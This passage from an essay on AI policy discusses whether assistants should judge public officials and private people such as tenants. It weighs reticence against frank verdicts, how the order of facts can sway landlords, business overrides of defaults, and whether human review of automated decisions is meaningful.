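Suppose a voter asks whether the mayor is trustworthy. The mayor has power over the voter and a press office to answer for her, and much of what she has done is on the public record. The first version of the Model Spec treated officials differently from private people on privacy. It allowed a model to give out an official's office phone number but not a personal one.

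Refusing to judge the mayor would mostly protect her from scrutiny. Judging her acts works well, because the assistant can report that she told the council a contract had gone out to tender and that auditors found it hadn't. If a court has convicted her of taking bribes, the assistant shouldn't bury the conviction among her achievements for the sake of a neutral tone.

Applying the standards of the person asking also works better here than it did in Ruth's case, because a voter isn't choosing someone else's home. A voter who cares most about buses can ask for the mayor's record on them, and another can ask about her honesty. Giving several perspectives is useful too, since voters disagree about whether a mayor who broke a promise on taxes was dishonest or sensible.

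A plain verdict does the most damage in this case because so many people would hear it at once. Suppose that 100,000 voters ask about the mayor, and the assistant's answer turns 2% of them against her. She loses 2,000 votes. If those 2,000 people had instead followed friends who were as likely to favour her as to oppose her, the difference between the two groups would typically be about 45 people. The assistant could therefore change the result of a close election that the friends would not have changed. An assistant's owner may also have an interest in who wins, as xAI's line about Musk and Trump suggests.

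A rule about public officials should allow more facts and more criticism of acts than a rule about tenants, but it should discourage summing up the person just as strongly.

### Whether reticence is itself a shared verdict

Critics of reticence can object that it is also a single policy that one company applies to everyone. If a billion people get the answer "what you make of this is up to you", OpenAI has decided for all of them that frank opinions about people are a bad idea. The same objection applies to Cargill's proposal that assistants follow a cab rank rule.

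That is correct, but a uniform policy can produce different results. A country that lets everybody choose a religion has one policy for everyone and ends up with many religions. If the assistant leaves the decision about Daniel to ten landlords, they can still disagree.

The objection is stronger against the facts a reticent assistant chooses to report. Suppose ten landlords each have an independent 50% chance of accepting Daniel. The chance that all ten refuse him is about one in 1,000. If the assistant always mentions the late payments first, and this lowers each landlord's chance of accepting him to 30%, the chance that all ten refuse rises to about one in 35. That is nearly 30 times as high, even though each landlord decides separately and the assistant gives no verdict. A developer that adopts reticence should therefore test how its models select and order facts about people, as well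 as whether they give opinions.

A model that declines to judge people also does nothing to correct errors that human judges already share. If most landlords in a city distrust people with a certain surname, that distrust remains when the model leaves the decision to them. Telling them that a surname is no evidence of whether someone will pay rent would help, and the model could do this without judging any applicant.

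OpenAI makes reticence only a default, so a user who explicitly asks for a frank opinion can get one. This is a sensible compromise for most subjects. But when the opinion is about a private person, the user gives the permission, and the person who could be harmed by a mistaken opinion has no way to object.

### What businesses can change

Businesses can switch off the same default. OpenAI leaves them a lot of freedom, on the theory that a business that restricts its users too heavily will lose them to competitors. That is a reasonable way to protect users, but it doesn't protect the people a product judges, such as Daniel, who aren't its customers and can't switch to a competitor. A tenant-screening company's customers are landlords, who may well prefer a blunt answer.

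So the same model could hold back from judging an application when Ruth consults ChatGPT, but return "reject" when a letting agency's software submits the same application. The agency probably judges many more people than Ruth does. Some of the Spec's transparency commitments also cover only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages businesses to follow them but doesn't require it.

The agency is still limited by the Spec's root rules, the law and OpenAI's usage policies. European law already restricts automated decisions and social scoring. The usage policies bind OpenAI's customers separately from the Spec. The October 2025 version bans social scoring and prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include housing, employment and credit.

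These policies come closer than the Spec's defaults to addressing the situation in which a common judge can do the most harm. Their effect depends largely on what counts as review. A clerk who confirms 200 rejections an hour has 18 seconds for each applicant, which is hardly enough time to read a reference. In a real review, the clerk would look at the application before seeing the model's answer, and would sometimes disagree with it.
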